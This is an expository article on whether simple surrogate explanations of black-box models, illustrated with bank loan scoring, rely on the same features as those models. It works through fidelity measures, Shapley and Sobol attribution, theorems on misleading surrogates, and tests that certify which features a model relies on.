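# Whether a surrogate explanation relies on the same features as the model it explains

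## Surrogate explanations and what it means for a model to use a feature

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, $g$, that imitates a complicated one, $f$, and that people read as an account of how $f$ works. The complicated model is called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term for a model whose function is too complicated for any human to follow, such as a deep neural network, or one that is proprietary, so that outsiders cannot inspect it. The surrogate usually takes a form that a person can read directly, such as the decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models (weighted sums with few terms) listed in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

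Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model $f$ that adds together several hundred decision trees. Its inputs, or features, are income, existing debt, late payments and length of the loan, taken from the application form and the credit file. Nobody can follow several hundred trees at once, so an analyst runs ten thousand old applications through $f$, records the scores, and fits one small tree to them. The data used to fit the small tree don't include whether anyone repaid. The small tree is a global surrogate because it is meant to approximate $f$ over the whole range of applicants.

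A customer who has just been refused wants an explanation of her own case. The analyst can fit $g$ only to applications that resemble hers, which makes it a local surrogate. LIME, a widely used method, builds a local surrogate from altered copies of the input. Her local surrogate may look nothing like the one for a retired landlord, and neither has to resemble the global tree. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away such distinct regimes.

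### Prediction fidelity

Prediction fidelity is the closeness of $g$'s outputs to $f$'s outputs on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no decisions the common measure is accuracy, with the black box's decisions standing in for the right answers: the share of inputs on which $g(x) = f(x)$. For numerical scores it is R squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2},$$

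where $\bar{f}$ is the black box's average output on those inputs. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that returns the average every time scores 0, and a worse one goes negative.

Neither measure uses real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks and found several that copied the network closely but predicted actual outcomes worse than a linear model trained on the data. High fidelity is therefore evidence that $g$ copies $f$ well, but it provides little evidence about borrowers.

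The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on only half of these 50, but on all the other 950, still has an accuracy of 97.5%. Similarly, if the bank refuses one applicant in twenty, a surrogate that approves everybody has an accuracy of 95%. For such imbalanced data, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that computes fidelity separately for each class.

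All these figures are empirical, meaning they are computed from a finite list of points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts them with a much stronger requirement, that $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input in the domain. The bank's old applications follow the data distribution, the pattern of inputs that occur in practice, including the correlations between features. A fidelity score on those applications doesn't measure whether $g$ agrees with $f$ on combinations of feature values that never appear in them.

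### Three meanings of "the model uses this feature"

People who say that a model uses a feature may mean that the feature appears in the model's formula, that changing the feature alone changes the output, or that the feature and the output are statistically associated. All three are often true at once, so they are easy to confuse.

A short rule shows how a model can use a feature in one sense but not in another. The rule first checks whether an application comes from the main branch, a step left over from an earlier version. Whatever the branch, it then refuses the application if there is a late payment on file. Suppose also that late payments are equally common at every branch, and that all applicants with a late payment, and no others, have a prepaid phone.

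| Feature | Appears in the formula | Changing it alone changes the output | Associated with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | yes | yes | yes |
| Branch | yes | no | no |
| Prepaid phone | no | no | yes |

Whether a feature appears in the formula depends on how someone wrote the program. A programmer could delete the branch test and every decision would stay the same. A feature's association with the decisions depends on the applicants as much as on the rule. If prepaid phones became equally common among applicants with and without late payments, the association between phones and refusals would disappear even though the rule had not changed.

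A feature can also affect decisions without being associated with them. Suppose a lender approves short loans for salaried applicants and long loans for self-employed applicants, and refuses all others. If each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of applications, the lender approves half of the short loans and half of the long ones. Loan length alone therefore does not predict the decision, even though changing it would reverse every decision.

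From here on, "uses" has a causal meaning, which we call feature reliance. The black box relies on a feature if changing that feature, with all other inputs held fixed, changes its output. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally. For a function $f(x, y)$, the input $x$ is influential if and only if there are values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ with $f(x_1, y) \neq f(x_2, y)$. The prepaid phone is not influential by this definition. It is a proxy feature, which means it correlates closely enough with another feature to stand in for it.

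A drawback of this choice is that checking whether the rule relies on the phone requires an applicant with a late payment and a phone contract, and no such applicant exists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with a third feature equal to the product of the first two. Changing any one of the three alone usually makes the record inconsistent, as doubling the income in a loan file would if the debt-to-income ratio stayed the same. The model saw no such records in training, so its response may reflect extrapolation rather than anything it learned. This is a good reason not to read much into the size of an effect measured on those records, but reliance is still well defined, since $f$ returns an output for them too.

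The other drawback concerns discrimination. A lender may leave race out of its model but include postcodes that correlate closely with race. The model then relies on postcode but not on race, which doesn't settle whether it is fair. Datta and colleagues handle such cases with a separate notion called proxy use, in which some intermediate step of the computation is strongly associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. A model can therefore make proxy use of a trait without relying on the trait itself.

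### Attribution

A model either relies on a feature or doesn't, but most explanations give amounts. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to an output, under a stated method. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 such methods all simulate removing a feature and measure the effect on the model. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they define removal.

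Linear models are the easy case. If $f(x) = b + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in output per unit of feature $j$, and the feature's attribution for one applicant is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average. If each extra thousand of income lowers the predicted log-odds of default by 0.03, then income's attribution is +0.45 for an applicant who earns 30 thousand when the average is 45 thousand.

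Permutation importance works with any model, but it measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset rather than for a single prediction. The analyst shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and measures how much the model's performance drops.

Leave-one-out ablation measures how a model's output changes when one piece of a single input is deleted. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models by deleting one sentence of a prompt and measuring the shift in the log-odds of one answer over another. This needs only the probabilities of a few output words, which some companies disclose even for otherwise closed models.

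Leave-one-covariate-out, a method with a confusingly similar name, retrains the model without the feature. *Feature Importance* (2023) treats it as a measure of importance in the population, and it can be badly misleading about which features the original model uses. If the bank retrains its rule without late payments, the new model can use prepaid phones instead with no loss of accuracy. Late payments would then score zero, even though the original rule relied only on them.

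Removing one feature at a time has a blind spot of its own. If a lender refuses anyone with a late payment or a court judgment, and an applicant has both, deleting either one leaves the refusal in place. Leave-one-out ablation gives each of them zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each contributes on arrival. With two features,

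$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Score a refusal as 1 and treat an unknown item as absent from the file, and the late payment and the judgment get one half each.

In general, though, the unknown features have to be given values. Interventional Shapley values draw these from applicants at large. Conditional ones (also called observational) draw them only from applicants who match what is already known. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a case with the same structure as the prepaid phone: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and each is 1 half the time. Take an applicant with a late payment ($x_1 = 1$) and a prepaid phone ($x_2 = 1$). The expected output is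 ½ when neither feature is known, and 1 when the late payment or both features are known. The two versions differ only when the phone alone is known. The conditional version then gives an expected output of 1, because everyone with a prepaid phone has a late payment, while the interventional version still gives ½.

| Version | Late payment | Prepaid phone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |
| Interventional | ½ | 0 |

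So conditional Shapley values, unlike interventional ones, can credit a feature that the model does not rely on. This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional values credited body mass index even though it was not an input.

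Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues hold that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so the interventional version is correct. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, which seems the most sensible position. Using loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's features by both versions and reset the top ones to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen for a nearly linear model, because the interventional value is the change that resetting a feature produces. The conditional ranking did better in their other experiment, which simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes.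 It recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped. That helps a biologist who wants to learn about the genes. But whether a surrogate shares the black box's features is a question about the model, so the interventional version fits it better.

Attribution fidelity is how closely the attributions for $f$ and $g$ match when the same method computes them on the same inputs. It can be lower than prediction fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and found that every pair agreed less on sentence-level attributions than on answers. None of those models had been trained to copy another, so the result is only indirect evidence about surrogates that are.

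### Rudin's statement of the problem

In the best-known warning about surrogates, Rudin wrote that an explanation model that performs almost identically to a black box "might use completely different features". Her example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such models mostly depend on age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that a person is predicted to be arrested because he is black. Rudin argues that a well-known analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, has this problem.

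She also objects that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. A closer fit would reduce those errors, but it wouldn't necessarily make the surrogate use the same features as the black box. In the bank example, a surrogate that refuses everyone with a prepaid phone agrees with the rule on every application the bank has ever received, even though it uses a different feature.

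Rudin uses a hypothetical case to show that the mismatch is possible, but she doesn't estimate how often it occurs. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, also says the mismatch is possible in its online catalogue of evaluation methods, and concludes that evaluators should check the basis for each model's predictions separately.

A surrogate can include a feature that the black box does not rely on, or omit one that it does. The prepaid-phone surrogate makes both errors, but they can also occur separately. A tree limited to three splits may omit a fourth feature that the black box relies on without including any spurious ones. A linear surrogate that divides its weight between phones and late payments includes a spurious feature but omits nothing.

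American lending rules cover both errors. *Comment for 1002.9*, in the official interpretation of Regulation B from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applies to lenders that refuse credit on the basis of a scoring system. They may give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this to complex algorithms and warned in an endnote that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

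## Why matching predictions does not settle which features are used

Prepaid phones could stand in for late payments because the two coincided in every application the bank had received. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate that substitutes features in this way can match a black box's predictions perfectly and still mislead the people who read it. They assume that people find a model acceptable if it includes the features they expect to see, called desired features, and leaves out prohibited ones, such as race in a bail decision. People who see only a surrogate trust the black box if the surrogate is acceptable and disagrees with the black box in at most a share $\varepsilon_+$ of cases. The surrogate is potentially misleading if they would have reached the opposite verdict from the black box itself.

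### A perfect copy with a different feature

Their Theorem 3.1 is that a potentially misleading surrogate can have perfect prediction fidelity. The proof needs only two features. Let the desired feature $x_1$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let the prohibited feature $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. The black box thresholds one feature and the surrogate thresholds the other:

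$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_1\ge 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The error of the surrogate is the probability that it disagrees with the black box on a case drawn from the data distribution,

$$L(g,f)=P\big(g(x)\neq f(x)\big).$$

Since $x_2=x_1$ in every case that occurs, the two conditions are always both true or both false, so $L(g,f)=0$. But people who read $f$ would reject it, because it contains only the prohibited feature. If they read $g$ instead, they would trust $f$, because $g$ contains only the desired feature.

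The true outcome in this construction is also 1 exactly when $x_2\ge 0$, so both models predict it without error. More data from the same source would not distinguish them, because every new case would have $x_1=x_2$. The models differ only on cases that never arise. For example, if $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ drops from 1 to −1, the prediction of $f$ changes and that of $g$ does not. If the two features became independent, $f$ and $g$ would agree only half the time.

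### How much fidelity a surrogate loses by omitting a feature

Real features seldom match perfectly. Theorem 3.2 covers the more general case, in which the remaining features can reconstruct the prohibited ones fairly well. It involves three models besides the black box $f$ and its best surrogate $g$:

- $f_+$ is the best acceptable black box, which may be as complicated as $f$ but has no prohibited features.
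- $g'$ is the best surrogate for $f_+$, whatever features it contains.
- $g_+$ is the best acceptable surrogate for $f_+$.

Two quantities measure the cost of doing without the prohibited features. The restriction error, $\varepsilon_R=L(f_+,f)$, is how often the acceptable black box disagrees with the real one. The acceptable relative error, $\varepsilon_A=L(g_+,f_+)-L(g',f_+)$, is the extra disagreement that comes from insisting on an acceptable surrogate. (The paper prints this difference with its sign reversed, but the theorem holds with the order given here.) If people would reject $f$ on reading it, and

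$$L(g,f)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A\le\varepsilon_+,$$

then $g_+$ is potentially misleading.

Suppose people tolerate disagreement in 10% of cases, the best surrogate disagrees with the black box in 2%, the restriction error is 3%, and the acceptable relative error is 1%. The left side is then 2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9%, which is below 10%, so there is a surrogate with no prohibited features that people would accept as faithful.

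The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. Disagreement rates therefore add up along a chain:

$$\begin{aligned}L(g_+,f)&\le L(g_+,f_+)+\varepsilon_R\\&=L(g',f_+)+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_R\\&\le L(g,f_+)+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_R\\&\le L(g,f)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A.\end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because $g'$ is the best surrogate for $f_+$, so $g$ can't do better. The restriction error counts twice because the argument goes from $f$ to $f_+$ and back.

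Both theorems show that such a surrogate can exist, but not how likely an honest analyst is to end up with one. Their conditions aren't unusual, though. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a surrogate for a bail model that used race and gender. The surrogate used neither, yet it agreed with the model on 98.2% of held-out cases, compared with 98.9% for a surrogate that included them.

### Two imperfectly correlated features

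A Gaussian example gives exact figures for how strong a correlation has to be. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $r$, the black box returns $f=x_2$, and the surrogate may use only $x_1$. Then

$$x_2=r\,x_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $x_1$. No function of $x_1$ can predict $z$, so the best surrogate is $g=r\,x_1$ and its mean squared error is $1-r^2$. The variance of $f$ is 1, so R squared is simply $r^2$.

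For yes-or-no decisions, let the black box return $\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge0]$ and the surrogate $\mathbf{1}[x_1\ge0]$. Plot $x_1$ and $z$ as the coordinates of a point in the plane. Because they are independent standard Gaussians, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The condition $x_1\ge0$ picks out one half of the plane and $x_2\ge0$ picks out another half, turned through an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta=r$. The decisions differ only in two wedges of angle $\theta$, which together take up a share $\theta/\pi$ of the full circle. So

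$$P(\text{agree})=1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | R squared of the scores | Agreement of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 85.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 95.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 98.6% |

In every row, the black box relies only on $x_2$ and the surrogate only on $x_1$, so their interventional Shapley values don't overlap. An analyst who accepts any surrogate with 95% accuracy would accept this one once the correlation reaches about 0.988.

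The disagreements are concentrated near the threshold. At $r=0.9$, the surrogate and the model disagree about 2% of the time when $x_2$ is one standard deviation above the threshold, but about 42% of the time when it is a tenth of a standard deviation above. A test set with few borderline cases would therefore show an agreement rate higher than 85.6%.

### The smallest error without a feature

The same calculation works for any black box and any data distribution. Write $x_{-j}$ for all the features except feature $j$, and suppose $g$ uses only $x_{-j}$. Let $m=E[f\mid x_{-j}]$ be the black box's average output over cases that share the same values of $x_{-j}$. Then

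$$E(f-g)^2=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid x_{-j})\big]+E(m-g)^2.$$

There is no cross term because, among cases that share $x_{-j}$, the difference $m-g$ is constant and $f-m$ averages to zero. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $g=m$. The smallest squared error of any surrogate without feature $j$, however flexible, is therefore

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid x_{-j})\big].$$

The bound is how much the black box's output varies among cases that are alike in everything except feature $j$, averaged over all groups of such cases. In the Gaussian example it equals $1-r^2$. If the other features determine $j$ exactly, cases that are alike in those features are also alike in $j$, so the bound is zero. A surrogate can then omit $j$ without losing fidelity, as the prepaid-phone surrogate does.

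For a linear black box the bound is a product,

$$\beta_j^2\;E\big(x_j-E[x_j\mid x_{-j}]\big)^2.$$

*Feature Importance* calls the first factor the intrinsic importance of the feature. The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. So a low bound can come from a small coefficient or from a strong correlation with the other features, and prediction fidelity alone is not enough to tell which.

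Dividing the bound by the variance of $f$ gives the total Sobol index, $T_j$. This index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, prove that the index equals the relative squared error of the best approximation without the feature, even when the inputs are correlated. So the R squared of a surrogate without feature $j$ can't exceed $1-T_j$. If a surrogate omits race and still has an R squared of 0.98, race accounts for at most 2% of the variance in the scores beyond what the other features determine, but the black box may still use race.

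Checking features one at a time can also be deceptive. One of Hart and Gremaud's examples is

$$f=20x_1+16x_2+12x_3+10x_4+4x_5,$$

with Gaussian inputs that each have variance 1, some of them strongly correlated. At the strongest correlations they consider, the index is 0.0087 for $x_1$ and 0.0196 for $x_2$, but 0.4228 for the pair. A surrogate could therefore drop $x_1$, the feature with the largest coefficient, and keep an R squared of 0.99. It could drop $x_2$ instead at almost as little cost. Dropping both would bring R squared down to 0.58 at best. With independent inputs this can't happen, because the index for a pair is never larger than the sum of the two separate ones.

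Leave-one-covariate-out importance, which retrains a model without the feature, has the same form. According to *Feature Importance*, under squared error it equals $E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu\mid x_{-j})]$, where $\mu$ is the best possible prediction of the outcome from all the features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that conditional permutation importance targets the same quantity. This method replaces a feature's value with one drawn from cases that match on all the other features, instead of shuffling the whole column. They recommend this quantity for deciding which features are worth collecting, where a redundant feature deserves a low score, but not for explaining which features a model's predictions rely on. If an analyst treats the black box's scores as the outcome, this quantity measures the fidelity that a surrogate must lose by omitting the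 feature.

### A certificate that the black box relies on a feature

The bound becomes more useful with the two models swapped. Suppose the black box does not rely on feature $j$. Then $f$ is itself a function of $x_{-j}$, and as an approximation to $g$ its squared error must be at least $E[\mathrm{Var}(g\mid x_{-j})]$. So if

$$E(f-g)^2<E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g\mid x_{-j})\big],$$

the black box must rely on feature $j$. This condition is a certificate, and an analyst can check it without opening the black box. The left side needs only the outputs of both models on the same cases, and the right side needs only the surrogate and the inputs.

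Take $f=x_1+x_2$ and $g=x_1+0.9x_2$, with standard Gaussian features and $r=0.5$. The difference between the models is $0.1x_2$, so the squared error is 0.01. For $x_2$, the right side is $0.81\times0.75=0.6075$, and for $x_1$ it is 0.75. Both are far above 0.01, so the black box relies on both features.

Take the black box $f=x_2$ and the surrogate $g=0.9x_1$, with $r=0.9$. The squared error is 0.19. The right side for $x_1$ is $0.81\times0.19=0.154$, which is smaller, so there is no certificate for $x_1$. This is correct, because the black box doesn't rely on $x_1$. For any $r$, the surrogate $g=rx_1$ has error $1-r^2$ and right side $r^2(1-r^2)$, which is never larger than the error, so a stronger correlation doesn't produce a false certificate. The right side is zero for $x_2$, as it is for any feature the surrogate omits, so the certificate can never detect such a feature.

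It can also miss features that both models use. In the example with $f=x_1+x_2$, the right side for $x_2$ falls below 0.01 once the correlation exceeds about 0.994. So the lack of a certificate is no evidence that the black box doesn't rely on a feature.

When decisions are coded as 0 and 1, the squared error is the share of cases on which the models disagree. The lender described earlier approves short loans for salaried applicants and long loans for self-employed ones. If a surrogate with that rule disagrees with an unknown black box in 3% of cases, the squared error is 0.03. Among applicants with the same type of employment, the surrogate approves half, so the variance of its decisions is 0.25. Because the error is smaller than this variance, the black box must rely on loan length, even though loan length alone has no association with the surrogate's decisions.

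Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, gives a version of this certificate for simulations, where engineers often replace a slow program with a fast surrogate. If the surrogate's total Sobol index for a variable exceeds the squared error divided by the variance of $f$, the program's total index for that variable is above zero. Panin assumes independent inputs, which the argument above does not need.

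When features are independent, however, a very close match in predictions does roughly determine how much each feature matters. Panin proves that the total indices of $f$ and $g$ then differ by at most $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ for every feature. At an R squared of 0.99, that limit is 0.1, and a feature with an index of zero in the black box can have an index of at most 0.01 in the surrogate. The guarantee weakens quickly as R squared falls. At 0.9, which many analysts would consider good, the indices can differ by as much as 0.32.

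### What the certificate requires

The certificate is valid only if the data contain all the black box's inputs. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are standard Gaussians, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, and $x_1$ is independent of both. The black box $f$ returns $x_3$, but the analyst has only $x_1$ and $x_2$ and uses a surrogate that returns $x_2$. The mean squared error is 0.02 and the variance of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is 1, so the inequality holds by a wide margin even though the black box doesn't rely on $x_2$. The proof fails because $f$ is not a function of $x_1$, the only remaining column. An outside auditor who doesn't know what a lender takes from the credit file can't rule out a missing input like $x_3$.

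The analyst also has to estimate the conditional variance. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, give an equivalent formula that suggests a way to do this. For each case, the analyst draws two values of feature $j$ from its distribution among cases with the same $x_{-j}$, runs the surrogate on both, and takes half the squared difference between the outputs. The average over many cases estimates $E[\mathrm{Var}(g\mid x_{-j})]$. With more than a few features, hardly any two cases have exactly the same $x_{-j}$, so the analyst needs a model of how feature $j$ depends on the others.

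Shuffling the column instead can produce a false certificate. If the construction for Theorem 3.1 uses the raw values $f=x_2$ and $g=x_1$ instead of thresholds, the error and the variance of $x_1$ given $x_2$ are both zero, so there is correctly no certificate. But if the analyst shuffles $x_1$, the variance appears to be 1, which wrongly suggests that the black box relies on $x_1$. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, criticise LIME and SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, for this kind of sampling. They illustrate the problem with a well-known set of iris measurements, in which petal length and width are closely correlated. Resampling the widths alone produces combinations unlike those of the flowers in the data.

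Zhang and Janson also offer a more sensitive test. Their method, floodgate, addresses how strongly an outcome depends on one variable given the others. With the black box's score as the outcome and the surrogate as what they call a working function, their central inequality is

$$\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,g\mid x_{-j})\big]}{\sqrt{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g\mid x_{-j})\big]}}\;\le\;\sqrt{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid x_{-j})\big]}.$$

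If the black box doesn't rely on $j$, the right side is zero, so a positive left side shows that it does. The left side is positive when the surrogate's output tends to move with the black box's as $j$ varies and the other features stay the same, even if the surrogate is inaccurate overall. In the example with $f=x_1+x_2$, $g=x_1+0.9x_2$ and $r=0.5$, the left side is $0.675/\sqrt{0.6075}=0.866$, exactly equal to the right side. At $r=0.995$, where the simpler certificate fails, both sides are still about 0.1.

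To apply this to a finite sample, floodgate takes the surrogate's output for each case and subtracts the surrogate's average output over cases with the same $x_{-j}$. It multiplies that difference by the black box's score, averages the products, and divides by the square root of the average conditional variance. Subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a lower confidence bound, valid in large samples. Like the simpler certificate, the method needs the distribution of feature $j$ given the others. Zhang and Janson suggest that this distribution can come from a randomised experiment, expert knowledge or a large set of unlabelled cases. An analyst with many old applications is therefore fairly well placed to use the method, even without repayment records.

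### Agreement outside the data distribution

If $f(x)=g(x)$ for every possible combination of feature values, the two models must rely on the same features, because changing any feature $j$ alone has the same effect on both outputs. Any attribution method that depends only on inputs and outputs will also give them identical attributions.

Some attribution methods can give different attributions to two networks that have equal outputs on all inputs but different internal structures. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes an axiom that rules this out, *implementation invariance*, and shows that DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it. Both methods pass credit backwards from layer to layer using finite differences instead of gradients. The chain rule makes gradients independent of the implementation, but it doesn't hold for finite differences. With such methods,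 two models can therefore receive different attributions even when they rely on the same features.

A surrogate can sometimes match its model on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into a single decision tree that always gives the same output. The method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be too large to read. In principle, the bank's several hundred trees could become one tree that relies on each feature exactly as they do.

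A surrogate fitted to old applications is matched to the model on far fewer inputs. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible applications, and ten thousand old ones cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them. The survey also discusses a middle course of requiring exact agreement on all plausible inputs, such as those close to the data. This rules out many poor surrogates, but not the prepaid-phone surrogate if prepaid phones and late payments coincide on every plausible input.

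A surrogate that always agrees with the black box on the data distribution can rely on different features only if some combinations of features have zero probability, as in Theorem 3.1. A surrogate with near-perfect fidelity can rely on different features even when every combination can occur, because it can be wrong on the rare cases where two usually correlated features differ and still score well.

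Some definitions of dependence hide the first problem. Hart and Gremaud count a function as independent of a variable if the variable makes no difference outside a set of inputs with probability zero. If $x_1=x_2$ in all cases, the black box $\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge0]$ depends on neither feature by this definition, because no two possible cases have the same value for one feature and different values for the other. The definition is sensible for deciding which variables to keep in a simulation, but it gives the wrong answer about what the black box would do if someone changed $x_2$.

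### Identical policies with different attributions

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that disagree on individual predictions from models that make the same prediction using different evidence. In engineering, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates of one system can yield conflicting attributions. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on BoolQ and found that the median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for answers but 0.451 for attributions.

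Those models didn't agree perfectly, so their attributions could differ for that reason. Gross, Betten and Spieker largely removed this disagreement in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (December 2025). They studied policies (models that choose an action in each situation) for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, then trained 100 neural networks from different random starting points to imitate its choices, much as an analyst trains a surrogate to imitate a black box.

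Gross and colleagues compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can reach and the probability of each. A few test runs would not have established that two networks behave identically, because passengers appear at random places. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically on the five-job task and always completed it. But when the researchers ranked the ten input features by how sensitive each network's output was to small changes in them, the rankings differed. For example, fuel ranked second for some networks, while the taxi's horizontal position ranked second for others.

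They then gave more jobs to five of the identical policies with different rankings. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

An optimal policy succeeds every time, even with ten jobs. The experiment is good evidence that identical behaviour on one distribution does not determine behaviour on others, but weaker evidence about which features the networks rely on. The rankings average over every situation in the training data, including ones that a successful taxi never reaches, whereas the model checker compares only the situations that a policy reaches. The rankings also measure the sensitivity of the network's output, which can vary between networks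 that choose the same action. The researchers did not test whether the differences in ranking caused the differences in success on the longer tasks.

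## How a global surrogate chooses its features

Many surrogates can match a black box about equally well, so the features in the explanation depend on how the analyst fits the surrogate. The fitting procedure favors surrogates whose outputs match the black box's, and it usually favors small ones too. It doesn't test which features the black box relies on.

### Fitting a tree to a black box's outputs

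The algorithm that builds the bank's small tree starts with all the old applications in one group, each labelled with the black box's decision. It tries every feature and threshold, and chooses the yes-or-no question that best separates refusals from approvals. It then splits each new group in the same way until the tree is as large as a person can comfortably read. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts its most common label.

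Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measure how mixed the labels in a group are by

$$H(C)=P(C)\Big(1-\sum_y P\big(f(x)=y\mid C\big)^2\Big),$$

where $C$ is the list of conditions that lead to the group. The gain from splitting the group on feature $j$ at threshold $t$ is

$$G(j,t)=H(C)-H(C,\;x_j\le t)-H(C,\;x_j>t).$$

Suppose the black box refuses only the 200 applicants out of 1,000 who have a late payment. Prepaid phones are also common to 200 applicants, 190 of whom have a late payment. Before any split, $H$ is $1-0.8^2-0.2^2=0.32$. Splitting on late payments leaves two pure groups, so the gain is 0.32. Splitting on phones gives a gain of only 0.281. The tree therefore splits on late payments, which reproduces every decision, and does not use phones.

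The tree is correct here because the black box follows a rule that one split can express. When it doesn't, a feature that the black box ignores can have the largest gain. Let the black box be $f=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, such as standardised card debt and car loans. A third Gaussian, $x_3$, represents monthly outgoings and has a correlation of 0.9 with $f$ but isn't in the formula. For numerical outputs, the tree chooses the split that removes the most variance. Splitting a Gaussian feature at its mean removes a share $2\rho^2/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the feature's correlation with the output. That is 52% for $x_3$ but only 32% for $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the tree splits on $x_3$ first, however much data the analyst has.

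This is a problem for people who read a tree from the top down. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a companion paper by Bastani et al., defends this step-by-step search partly by arguing that more relevant features occur higher in the tree. That is true if "relevant" means predictive of the black box's output, but not if it means that the black box relies on the feature.

### Near-ties between correlated features

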